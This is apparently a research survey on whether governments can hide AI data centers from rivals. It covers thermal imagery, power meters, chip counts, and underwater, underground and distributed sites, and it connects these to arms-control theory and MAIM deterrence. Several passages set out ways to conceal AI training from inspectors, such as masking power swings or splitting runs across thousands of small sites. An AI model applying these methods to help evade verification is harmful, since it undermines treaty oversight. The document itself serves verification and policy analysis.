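Grid records leave out electricity that a site generates for itself. At the first Colossus site, turbines powered the first phase of chips before the new substation was connected. Grid records from that period would have listed an old substation at 8 MW, while the turbines next to it could generate 421 MW. An analyst relying on those records might have concluded that one of the world's largest AI sites was nearly idle. Crusoe's planned off-grid power plant at Goodnight would create the same gap in the records.

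An air permit for the generators usually fills this gap. Because of the exemption, the temporary turbines at Southaven had no such permit, and neither xAI nor the regulator announced them. The NAACP's lawyers obtained the models, numbers and arrival dates by requesting the regulator's emails under public records law. Even these details were inconsistent, as xAI's consultant first gave the combined capacity of 18 turbines as 400.5 MW and later supplied figures that added up to at least 354 MW.

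The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, supply a data center in Tennessee, so anyone who checked only Tennessee's records, or only images of the data center itself, would miss a large part of its power supply. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put the turbines in Mississippi to get approval faster.

### What meters could show

An electricity meter records how much power a site uses, which can be well below its capacity. If consumption rose from 5 MW to 100 MW over two months, the utility would know that the owner was bringing chips into service. If it stayed near zero, the building would be empty or have another source of power. Meters for large customers commonly record consumption every few minutes, which is often enough to follow a start-up but not to capture second-to-second changes.

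Grid operators also have much faster sensors. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current at points on the transmission network dozens of times a second, mainly to detect disturbances. A unit at the substation serving a data center could record rapid changes in the data center's load. Farther away, the signal would be mixed with everything else on the network, and a small data center would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary demand.

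### Can power draw reveal training?

Power draw swings during training because the chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results and wait for the slowest to finish before starting again. Calculating uses more power than waiting, so the whole group's consumption rises and falls, often every few seconds. It also falls when the company pauses training to save progress or when a component fails.

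A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the power of each of N chips typically varies by an amount s around its average. Then the total varies by about

$$N s \ \text{ if the chips move together}, \qquad \sqrt{N}\, s \ \text{ if they vary independently}$$

If 16,384 chips each vary by 300 watts, their total power draw swings by about 4.9 megawatts when they move together, but by only 38 kilowatts when they vary independently. Chips answering different users' requests are less synchronized, so many of their ups and downs cancel out. Their total draw tends to follow the number of users, rising in the day and falling at night.

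Interruptions provide another clue. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite a training run in which Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. They estimate that 100,000 such chips need around 150 MW with their servers and network, which implies about 25 MW for Meta's run. Each time the run stopped, much of that load could have disappeared at once and come back when training resumed. (The main subject of their paper is underwater sites, whose heat they think a satellite would be unlikely to detect outside shallow, calm water.)

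An owner who wanted to conceal training could blur these patterns by having chips do useless calculations while they wait, using batteries to absorb the swings, or training a model and serving users at the same time. Owners also have an innocent reason to smooth their consumption, because rapid swings strain generators and the grid. A steady load is therefore poor evidence that a site is not training. Some training also resembles ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and generating them is much the same work as responding to users.

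In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that it is likely to be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power consumption if a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They think it could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, since they could then match power readings to known tasks on the same chips. This is an expert judgment without experimental support, but it is credible because there are ways to disguise a load.

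### Who can get the evidence

| Evidence | Who can get it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat thermal images | Anyone, free of charge | Rough signs of operation at the largest sites |
| Commercial thermal satellite images | Anyone the seller will supply; some states have their own satellites | Operation, and location if the site is already suspected |
| Thermal images from aircraft or drones | Anyone allowed to fly nearby; a foreign state would normally need consent | Operation, unit by unit |
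| Interconnection filings and load reports | The utility, the grid operator and often the host government; anyone, for the published part | Existence, approximate location and planned size |
| Records of on-site generators | The regulator; anyone, where the law requires disclosure | Existence, location and size of the power supply |
| Utility meters | The owner and the utility; the host government if it has the legal power; a foreign state only by agreement or espionage | Operation and actual power use |
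| Fast grid sensors | The grid operator, and others on the same terms as for meters | Operation, with weak clues to use |

The evidence that reveals most about how a data center operates is the hardest for a foreign state to get. It can buy or take satellite images, but reading a meter requires the host's cooperation or a successful spy. Openness in the host country makes such evidence much easier to get. An analyst in Beijing can view Floodlight's drone images and read the emails in Earthjustice's letter as easily as one in Washington.

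A host government could share its meter readings to reassure a rival. The rival would have to decide whether the readings were genuine and whether they covered all the power reaching the site. Repeated thermal images could expose a crude lie, such as a reading near zero from a site whose cooling equipment was always warm, but they could not confirm that the site was drawing 100 MW rather than 150 MW.

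## Tests and estimates of whether a data center can be hidden

Most of the data centers that researchers have measured belong to companies that made little effort to hide them, but a nervous rival worries more about a site that a government has concealed. The evidence on whether a government could hide a data center consists of tests on undisguised sites, engineering estimates and counts of the world's AI chips. None of it comes from an attempt to find one that someone was trying to hide.

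### Two tests on undisguised sites

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests largely on a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. In 2025 he published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. They report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

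They do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If a classifier misses a fraction m of large sites, the chance that it finds all n of those in a sample is

$$(1-m)^n$$

A classifier that missed one in ten large sites would still find 20 out of 20 about 12 percent of the time. The result for small sites is similarly weak, since a classifier that recognized half of them would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

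The test also does not show that detection begins to fail at 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

Searching a whole country also requires a low rate of false alarms, and a larger test gives some idea of how difficult that is. For *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) collected 18,756 satellite images of airports, power plants, data centers and other infrastructure, and tested how well seven AI models could tell the types apart. Each image covered 600 by 600 meters at a resolution of ten meters, too coarse to show individual cooling units. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6 percent on data centers.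 F1 combines the share of data centers that the model found with the share of its data center identifications that were correct.

That is a good result for free images, but the models' task was easier than searching for data centers. Every image was centered on infrastructure that volunteers had already marked on OpenStreetMap, a public map, so the models only had to identify its type. Covering China would take about 27 million images of this size. A model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 27,000 false alarms, many times the number of large data centers in the world. Analysts would have to rule these out with sharper images or other evidence.

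### What fades as a site gets smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten also make an engineering argument for a limit near 10 MW, and it is more convincing than Clymer's test. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably have them, even though its computing equipment fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building therefore looks out of place.

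A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. Images from aircraft are sharper, but they show the same ordinary equipment.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What the cooling resembles | Satellite detection without disguise | Satellite detection with disguise |
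|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | Heavy industry or a very large building | Works | Works in part |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling for a much larger building | Works | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling for a hospital or hotel | Fails | Fails |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Fails | Fails |

The last two columns give Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments. Their ratings for disguised sites are not based on any test, and they say it is very uncertain how much an owner could hide through active concealment.

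Smaller data centers are also harder to identify by their electricity use. A 10 MW data center runs day and night, so its demand is unusually flat, and its utility would notice such a large customer. But paper mills, chemical plants, smelters and chip factories also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 of these mines, some using as much as 500 MW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. A utility that found an unexplained 10 MW load would have a reason to investigate, but could not conclude that it was an AI data center. A 0.1 MW data center would be one of millions of commercial customers with similar demand.

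A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs a much more conspicuous power supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters, which need comparable power. It says that probably no large data center now runs on buried lines. A state could instead generate the power on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not rule out secret generation on the scale needed, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

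Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of this range would be difficult. Such a site would be small compared with Colossus 2, but Huawei's Horinger site, apparently among the largest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. An undeclared site of that size could noticeably change an outsider's estimate of what China can do.

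A hidden data center could also train a powerful model. At 30 percent of their peak rate, 100,000 H100s would need about three weeks to do the 10^26 calculations of a recent frontier training run, and 10,000 would need about six and a half months. The owner would still be at a severe disadvantage in developing new models, because companies use many times more computing for experiments than for the final run.

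### Counting the world's chips

Counting chips also lets outsiders put an upper limit on how much could be hidden. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate the total fairly well from those companies' sales. Subtracting the chips with known owners gives the number that unknown owners could hold.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unspecified owners in China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small but known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these. They suggest around a million would remain untraced, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

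The total appears to be in H100-equivalents and to run through the end of 2025. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, also uses Epoch AI's estimates and gives a matching total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for chips sold from 2022 through 2025.

The total must have grown a lot since then. The three largest known sites average slightly more than one H100-equivalent per kilowatt of IT power. At that rate, the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's database at the end of November 2026 would be about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's capacity, which implies a total of roughly 36 million. With the uncertainty in coverage alone, the total could be anywhere from 21 to 56 million. If one-twentieth of the total is still unaccounted for, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, nearly two million H100-equivalents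 are now missing from the count.

Even a perfect count of owners would not set a strict limit, because a known owner could keep some of its chips at an unknown site. The limit is also too loose to help much with a single large site. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw roughly a gigawatt, and satellites would probably reveal it long before a count of chips did. Such counts are more useful for judging how much computing capacity a state could have spread over many smaller sites.

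Smuggling gives an idea of how large the gap can be. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity and eight times Horinger's. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Smuggled chips need not be in secret data centers, but an American analyst who counted only legal sales and Chinese production would miss them.

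### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

An owner might try to hide a data center by putting it where satellites cannot see it. In the most detailed study of this option, from September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, and their design divides it among 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

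Existing underwater data centers are much smaller. A capsule that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 drew 0.24 MW, less than a six-hundredth of what this cluster would need. A partly submerged Chinese site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. But undersea cables already carry far more than 200 MW, and the sea provides excellent cooling, so Teague and colleagues do not expect power or heat to prevent construction.

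The heat would also be hard to see. The temperature rise in the water is approximately

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{C\,v\,w\,d}$$

where P is the heat released per second, C is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, v is the speed of the water, w is the width of the cluster across the flow, and d is the depth of water through which the heat mixes. In a nearly still lake, a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide could warm the water by about 0.7 degrees, or by 2.4 degrees in summer, when the heat stays in the top ten meters. Either would stand out from natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. On most open coasts, moving water would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than it varies naturally.

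HotSat-2's sharp thermal images would not solve this problem. Measuring sea temperature requires two long-wave infrared channels to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 lacks these, and the satellites that have them produce much coarser images.

Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but Teague and colleagues estimate that they would have to be within about 5 to 20 km. That is inside the 22 km of territorial sea a coastal state controls, so a rival would need permission or have to place them secretly. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so even a clear recording would not identify a data center. An underwater vehicle with sonar could produce a much clearer image, but an alert host would probably notice it.

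Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the main obstacle. On land, a technician can often fix the kind of fault that repeatedly interrupted Meta's training run by replacing a part or reseating a connector. Nobody can do this inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Less than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed, about one-eighth of the usual rate on land. But those servers had no AI chips, and the capsule lacked the dense optical connections that a training cluster needs. A government could install many spare connections and chips, but this would be expensive and take a lot of time.

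Outsiders would be most likely to detect the project during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules require similar skills, so analysts would have a limited number of shipyards to watch. About 60 ships in the world lay cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Radar satellites can follow these ships even when they switch off their tracking signals. Visits by repair ships might reveal the site later. This surveillance would fail if the builder had finished before anyone started watching, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

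A site on land would be easier to keep running because technicians could reach the equipment, and outsiders could mistake its construction for normal building work or mining. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state is more likely to hide a data center underground or inside what looks like an ordinary industrial building than underwater. Once running, though, a site on land might be easier to detect than one at sea. The comparison is plausible, but the paper gives it only a few sentences and none of the calculations that support its findings on underwater sites.

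An underground data center would still have to release its heat into air or water, and its builders would have to dispose of the excavated rock. Ground vibration sensors could provide further evidence, but they only work near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the sensors may not be able to distinguish a data center from other underground construction. States have built nuclear facilities underground, and some remained secret for years.

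### Many small sites instead of one

A developer could instead divide a training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Until recently this was impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before sending the others a compressed summary of what changed. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing, and the waste grows with the number of sites.

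Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread across sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, connected at home internet speeds. For a run of 10^25 calculations, the hardware would cost about three times as much as at a single site. A run of 10^26 would take more than 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

At that scale the model would also be considerably worse, because a large model does not fit in the memory of a small site and the developer has to train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. Rahman's adjustment for this implies the model would be only as good as one from a normal run of about 2 × 10^25 calculations. Rahman still concludes that a determined developer could exceed all the computing thresholds in existing and proposed AI rules this way. That matters for enforcing a treaty, but a government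 racing for a military lead would be paying billions for a model well behind the frontier.

The simulation also goes far beyond what developers have done. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, about 200 times fewer than 10^26. Rahman based the main efficiency penalties on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The penalties for thousands of copies could be larger or smaller, and researchers are still improving the methods.

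Larger sites would reduce the waste, but each would be easier to find. Spreading out also means that people have to install and repair equipment in thousands of places. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this would probably expose the operation. MIRI employs Rahman and has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. It estimates that a tighter limit on unregistered hardware would force a violator to use tens of thousands of sites, and says nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent.

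MIRI's argument assumes the treaty is already in force. By then, governments would have registered most of the world's chips, inspectors could visit suspicious sites, and whistleblowers would have legal protection and a reward. Without a treaty, a rival would have none of these and would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

### What informants and supply records add

People who know about a secret site may reveal it even if its owner has hidden it well from satellites. Three of the six main methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It supports whistleblower programs partly because they need no new technology, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

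A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. The secret would have a 90 percent chance of lasting the year if 100 people knew it, but only a 5 percent chance if 3,000 did, which is about as many as were working at Abilene in July 2025. In practice the chances are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff, threaten them, and tell most builders nothing about the building's purpose. An authoritarian state could probably keep a large project secret for longer than this calculation suggests.

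Supply records can lead investigators to chips whose owners do not advertise them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At $25,000 per H100, the price Rahman uses, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 600 chips. That is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, so the records are much more useful for identifying routes and buyers than for estimating totals.

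A record of who bought a chip may also not show where it is now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes claims by unnamed sources that smugglers had set up data centers abroad, waited for an inspection, and then moved the servers to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this. If the claims are true, an inspector could verify a site correctly and not know a few months later where its chips were.

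### Hiding size, purpose or the most valuable part

A government may accept that rivals will see a data center and hide only what is inside, which is much easier than hiding the whole site. Outsiders already have to infer which chips a building holds, as at Google's Omaha site. They can infer even less about which hall contains the newest equipment or an important model. An attacker who knows where a campus is may therefore not know which part of it matters, and a rival looking for reassurance has the same problem.

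*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a way for an inspector with a power meter to detect AI training that an operator is trying to disguise as other work. The detector looks for the regular power swings of training by tracing the most likely path of a slowly drifting frequency through noisy readings. All the readings came from a mathematical model because the researchers had no measurements from a real site. The method may work, but simulated data cannot show how often it would confuse training with other activity at a real data center. It also requires a meter at the site, so the inspector must already know where the site is.

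Military use is particularly hard to see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing capacity China needs by adding up its uses, and allows 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined. Its author is least confident in this number because military AI use leaves almost no public trace. A state can also do sensitive work in publicly known data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent.

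### Hidden from the public or from intelligence services

Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or existing database. It is therefore hard to tell from public evidence whether a major power's intelligence services know of a site. Those services may have sharper images, intercepted messages and agents inside the companies involved, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the services may have capabilities that do not appear in open research.

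A government trying to keep a large site secret from such a service would have to defeat all these methods for as long as the site was useful. The service needs only one good lead to concentrate its satellites and agents on a small area. Smaller states without these resources depend more on what researchers and journalists publish, so a site could be secret from them but well known in Washington or Beijing. An owner can rarely tell whether a hidden site has been found, because a service that finds one will often keep quiet to protect its source.

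## Theory: when being seen reassures a rival and when it invites attack

A government probably cannot hide its largest data centers from a major power, so it matters how the rival reacts to seeing them. There is little history of this with AI, but political scientists have studied the same question for warships, missiles and secret weapons programs. Their theories help explain why visibility sometimes calms a rival and sometimes tempts it to attack.

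### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two rivals could both save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect. They argue that states often refuse because inspectors would also learn things that help in a war.

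They set this out as a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which may build new weapons. In each round, A either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as invading, launching limited strikes or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons secretly. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A deal deters B from secret cheating if

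$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda G - k$$

S is the most A can offer B for complying, and it equals what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next round. The left side is the chance that A finds out, multiplied by the reward B would lose. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

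The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher if B can build the weapons quickly or if the weapons would greatly change the balance of power. If A's own spies and satellites meet this requirement, the two sides can make a "closed deal" without B's help in monitoring. Otherwise they need an "open deal", in which B admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports information.

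An open deal also has a maximum. If B reveals so much that A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, B will refuse to open up. This is the security requirement, and an open deal is possible only if

$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

If the information that proves compliance is also useful for targeting, the most monitoring one side will accept can be less than the least the other side needs, and then no level of monitoring suits both.

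In this model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however much B stood to gain by cheating. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave A no worse off. The obstacle to arms control in the model is that A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees.

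The model assumes that A may miss cheating but never receives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results qualitatively, though it would make deals harder to sustain. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because outsiders can easily mistake ordinary computing for something more threatening.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his own safety. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that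 had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors most wanted to search. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have shown the United States how to reach him. Saddam and his officials discuss this risk in captured recordings.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain refused to admit them. It feared they would discover how small its military stocks had become, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

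Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. For one factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

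The Iraqi case is strong evidence because the recordings document the motive, but the cases do not show how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, although this figure does not measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

### What the trade-off means for data centers

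Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires a few large plants and takes a long time, so it is fairly easy to monitor. A state can make the weapon quickly at many of its military bases, and the work can look like ordinary explosives testing, so monitoring it would require much more intrusive inspections.

Building a data center is slow and visible from space, like building a battleship, so rivals might be able to limit the number of very large sites using only their own satellites. But they can't see from outside how a data center is used, so any agreement about use would probably have to be made openly.

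Inspectors would add little to what an attacker knows about where to strike a site whose location is already public, though they might learn which hall matters most or see commercial and military secrets. Declaring a hidden site would reveal its location. The theory therefore predicts that states will resist declaring hidden sites more strongly than they resist admitting inspectors to known ones.

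Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be milder in a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, where outsiders already know a lot, than in a closed country whose military runs the sites. American AI companies might then tolerate inspections while a more secretive rival did not. The United States would be unlikely to accept inspections of only its own sites.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine a related dilemma in which states want to curb competition over military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often identical. Monitoring would therefore require access to both military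 and economic secrets. They suggest making military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones, so that inspectors could check the military systems while seeing less of everything else.

### When states show what they have

A state sometimes wants a rival to know about its weapons, because a secret weapon can't deter a rival that is unaware of it. But once the rival knows, it can prepare countermeasures. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that they are disputing the conventional wisdom about the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. Jensen adds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that a state may reveal a capability during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship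 less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

By Green and Long's reasoning, a government would be more willing to show a large data center if it had a dozen than if it had only one, which it could not soon replace. It would also be more willing to show a site that it thought the rival could not reach. But a government can do little to hide a gigawatt campus from satellites. It has more choice about what to reveal of the AI system inside, and might advertise what the system can do while keeping secret which site runs it.

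Better sensors leave a state with fewer of these choices. Coe and Vaynman argue that they help arms control, because a state that can see enough on its own does not need to ask for inspections. But Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that remote sensing and more accurate weapons have made a disarming nuclear first strike more feasible. States have traditionally protected their nuclear forces by hardening them, for example in reinforced silos, and by concealing them. According to Lieber and Press, accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and remote sensing has done the same to concealment. A state that expects to lose its weapons this way may feel pressure to use them early.

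Large data centers are already hard to conceal, but exposing them does much less damage to crisis stability than exposing submarines, because a country that lost its data centers could still retaliate if its submarines and missiles survived. The danger would be greater if AI itself could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it could not do so reliably, because nobody could test such an attack realistically in advance and the defender could use decoys, disconnect important systems from networks or deliver its weapons in other ways. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly expects its rival to gain this ability.

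### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose a state strikes its rival's data centers if

$$q \times r \times L > C$$

where q is its belief, from 0 to 1, that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, r is the share of that danger a strike would remove, L is the loss it fears, and C is the cost of striking. All the numbers below are invented, with L set at 100 and C at 20.

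| What the state can see | q | r | q × r × L | Does it strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sites | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | No |
| Known sites of unknown purpose | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32 | Yes |
| Known sites with verified use | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | No |
| Hidden sites that arouse suspicion | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21 | Yes, narrowly |

If the state learns only the locations, the score rises from 12 to 32. The state is no more worried than before, but it can now destroy most of what worries it. Knowing the locations also lowers the threshold that q must exceed for a strike to be worthwhile, from 0.67 to 0.25.

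Verification can more than make up for this, but only if it brings q below 0.15. If it lowered q only from 0.4 to 0.2, the score would be 16, and the state would not strike but would be more tempted than when the sites were hidden. Verification could also increase the danger. If inspectors confirmed the state's fears and raised q to 0.9, the score would be 72.

The target data can also remain useful after the reassurance has ended. If the owner expels the inspectors and q returns to 0.4, the score immediately goes back to 32, because the state still knows where the buildings are. An owner who doubts that an agreement will last therefore has a reason not to disclose hidden sites.

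Hiding is not always safer. In the last row, the state strikes even though it expects to remove less than a third of the danger, because secrecy has convinced it that something alarming is going on. The result is close, and raising C from 20 to 22 would reverse it.

The example treats C as fixed, but C depends mostly on how the rival would retaliate. With C at 100, the state would never strike, since neither q nor r can exceed 1. Between nuclear powers, C could easily be that high. The example also ignores the possibility that a state overestimates r because it thinks it has found every site, or attacks a building that had nothing to do with the danger.

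The example also leaves out bargaining. Before attacking, a state can threaten, impose sanctions or offer a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A can demand a more generous settlement when its prospects in war are better, so a state that exposes itself may avoid an attack but have to concede more. Finally, the example ignores that the rival can make the same calculation and may strike first.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

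One prominent proposal relies on AI projects being easy to see and attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, could dominate all others. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek sole control.

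Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM threatens to make a rival's AI project fail, beginning with limited sabotage and escalating if the rival continues. Their main example of what should trigger a response is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a regime could arise without anyone designing it.

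To make the threat, a state must know where a rival's project is and roughly what it is doing. Teague and colleagues note that deterrence depends on locating the rival's computing capacity, so their work on hidden sites has a purpose even without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this now, because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. They want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable", and they advise states not to harden data centers in ways that would look like a drastic escalation.

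In the worked example, this means deliberately keeping r high. The owner knows that its sites are exposed, so it is supposed to keep q low by avoiding anything that would alarm its rivals. The result resembles the third row of the table if the rivals can see that it has done so, but if they can see only the buildings, it resembles the second row, in which they strike.

### Seeing the building but not the research

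Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection at length in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are relatively easy to observe, but progress also depends on new algorithms and architectures and on more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It required much less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

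Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush toward superintelligence, or might miss a breakthrough that needed no new buildings. False alarms seem the more likely mistake if, as Epoch AI concludes, most AI computing capacity does not go to frontier AI.

He also describes how known sites could tempt a state into an early attack. If a breakthrough might take only days, a government with unclear intelligence has to choose between waiting for better evidence and striking while it still can. Its rival knows this and may attack first. Spying could reduce the uncertainty, but an agent who can tell how far a project has advanced may also be able to steal its secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for inspections.

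MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. A state can credibly threaten to respond to a forbidden activity only if it can detect it, and to detect automated AI research it would need the inspections first. AI also takes over research gradually, so no single step is obviously the forbidden one. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

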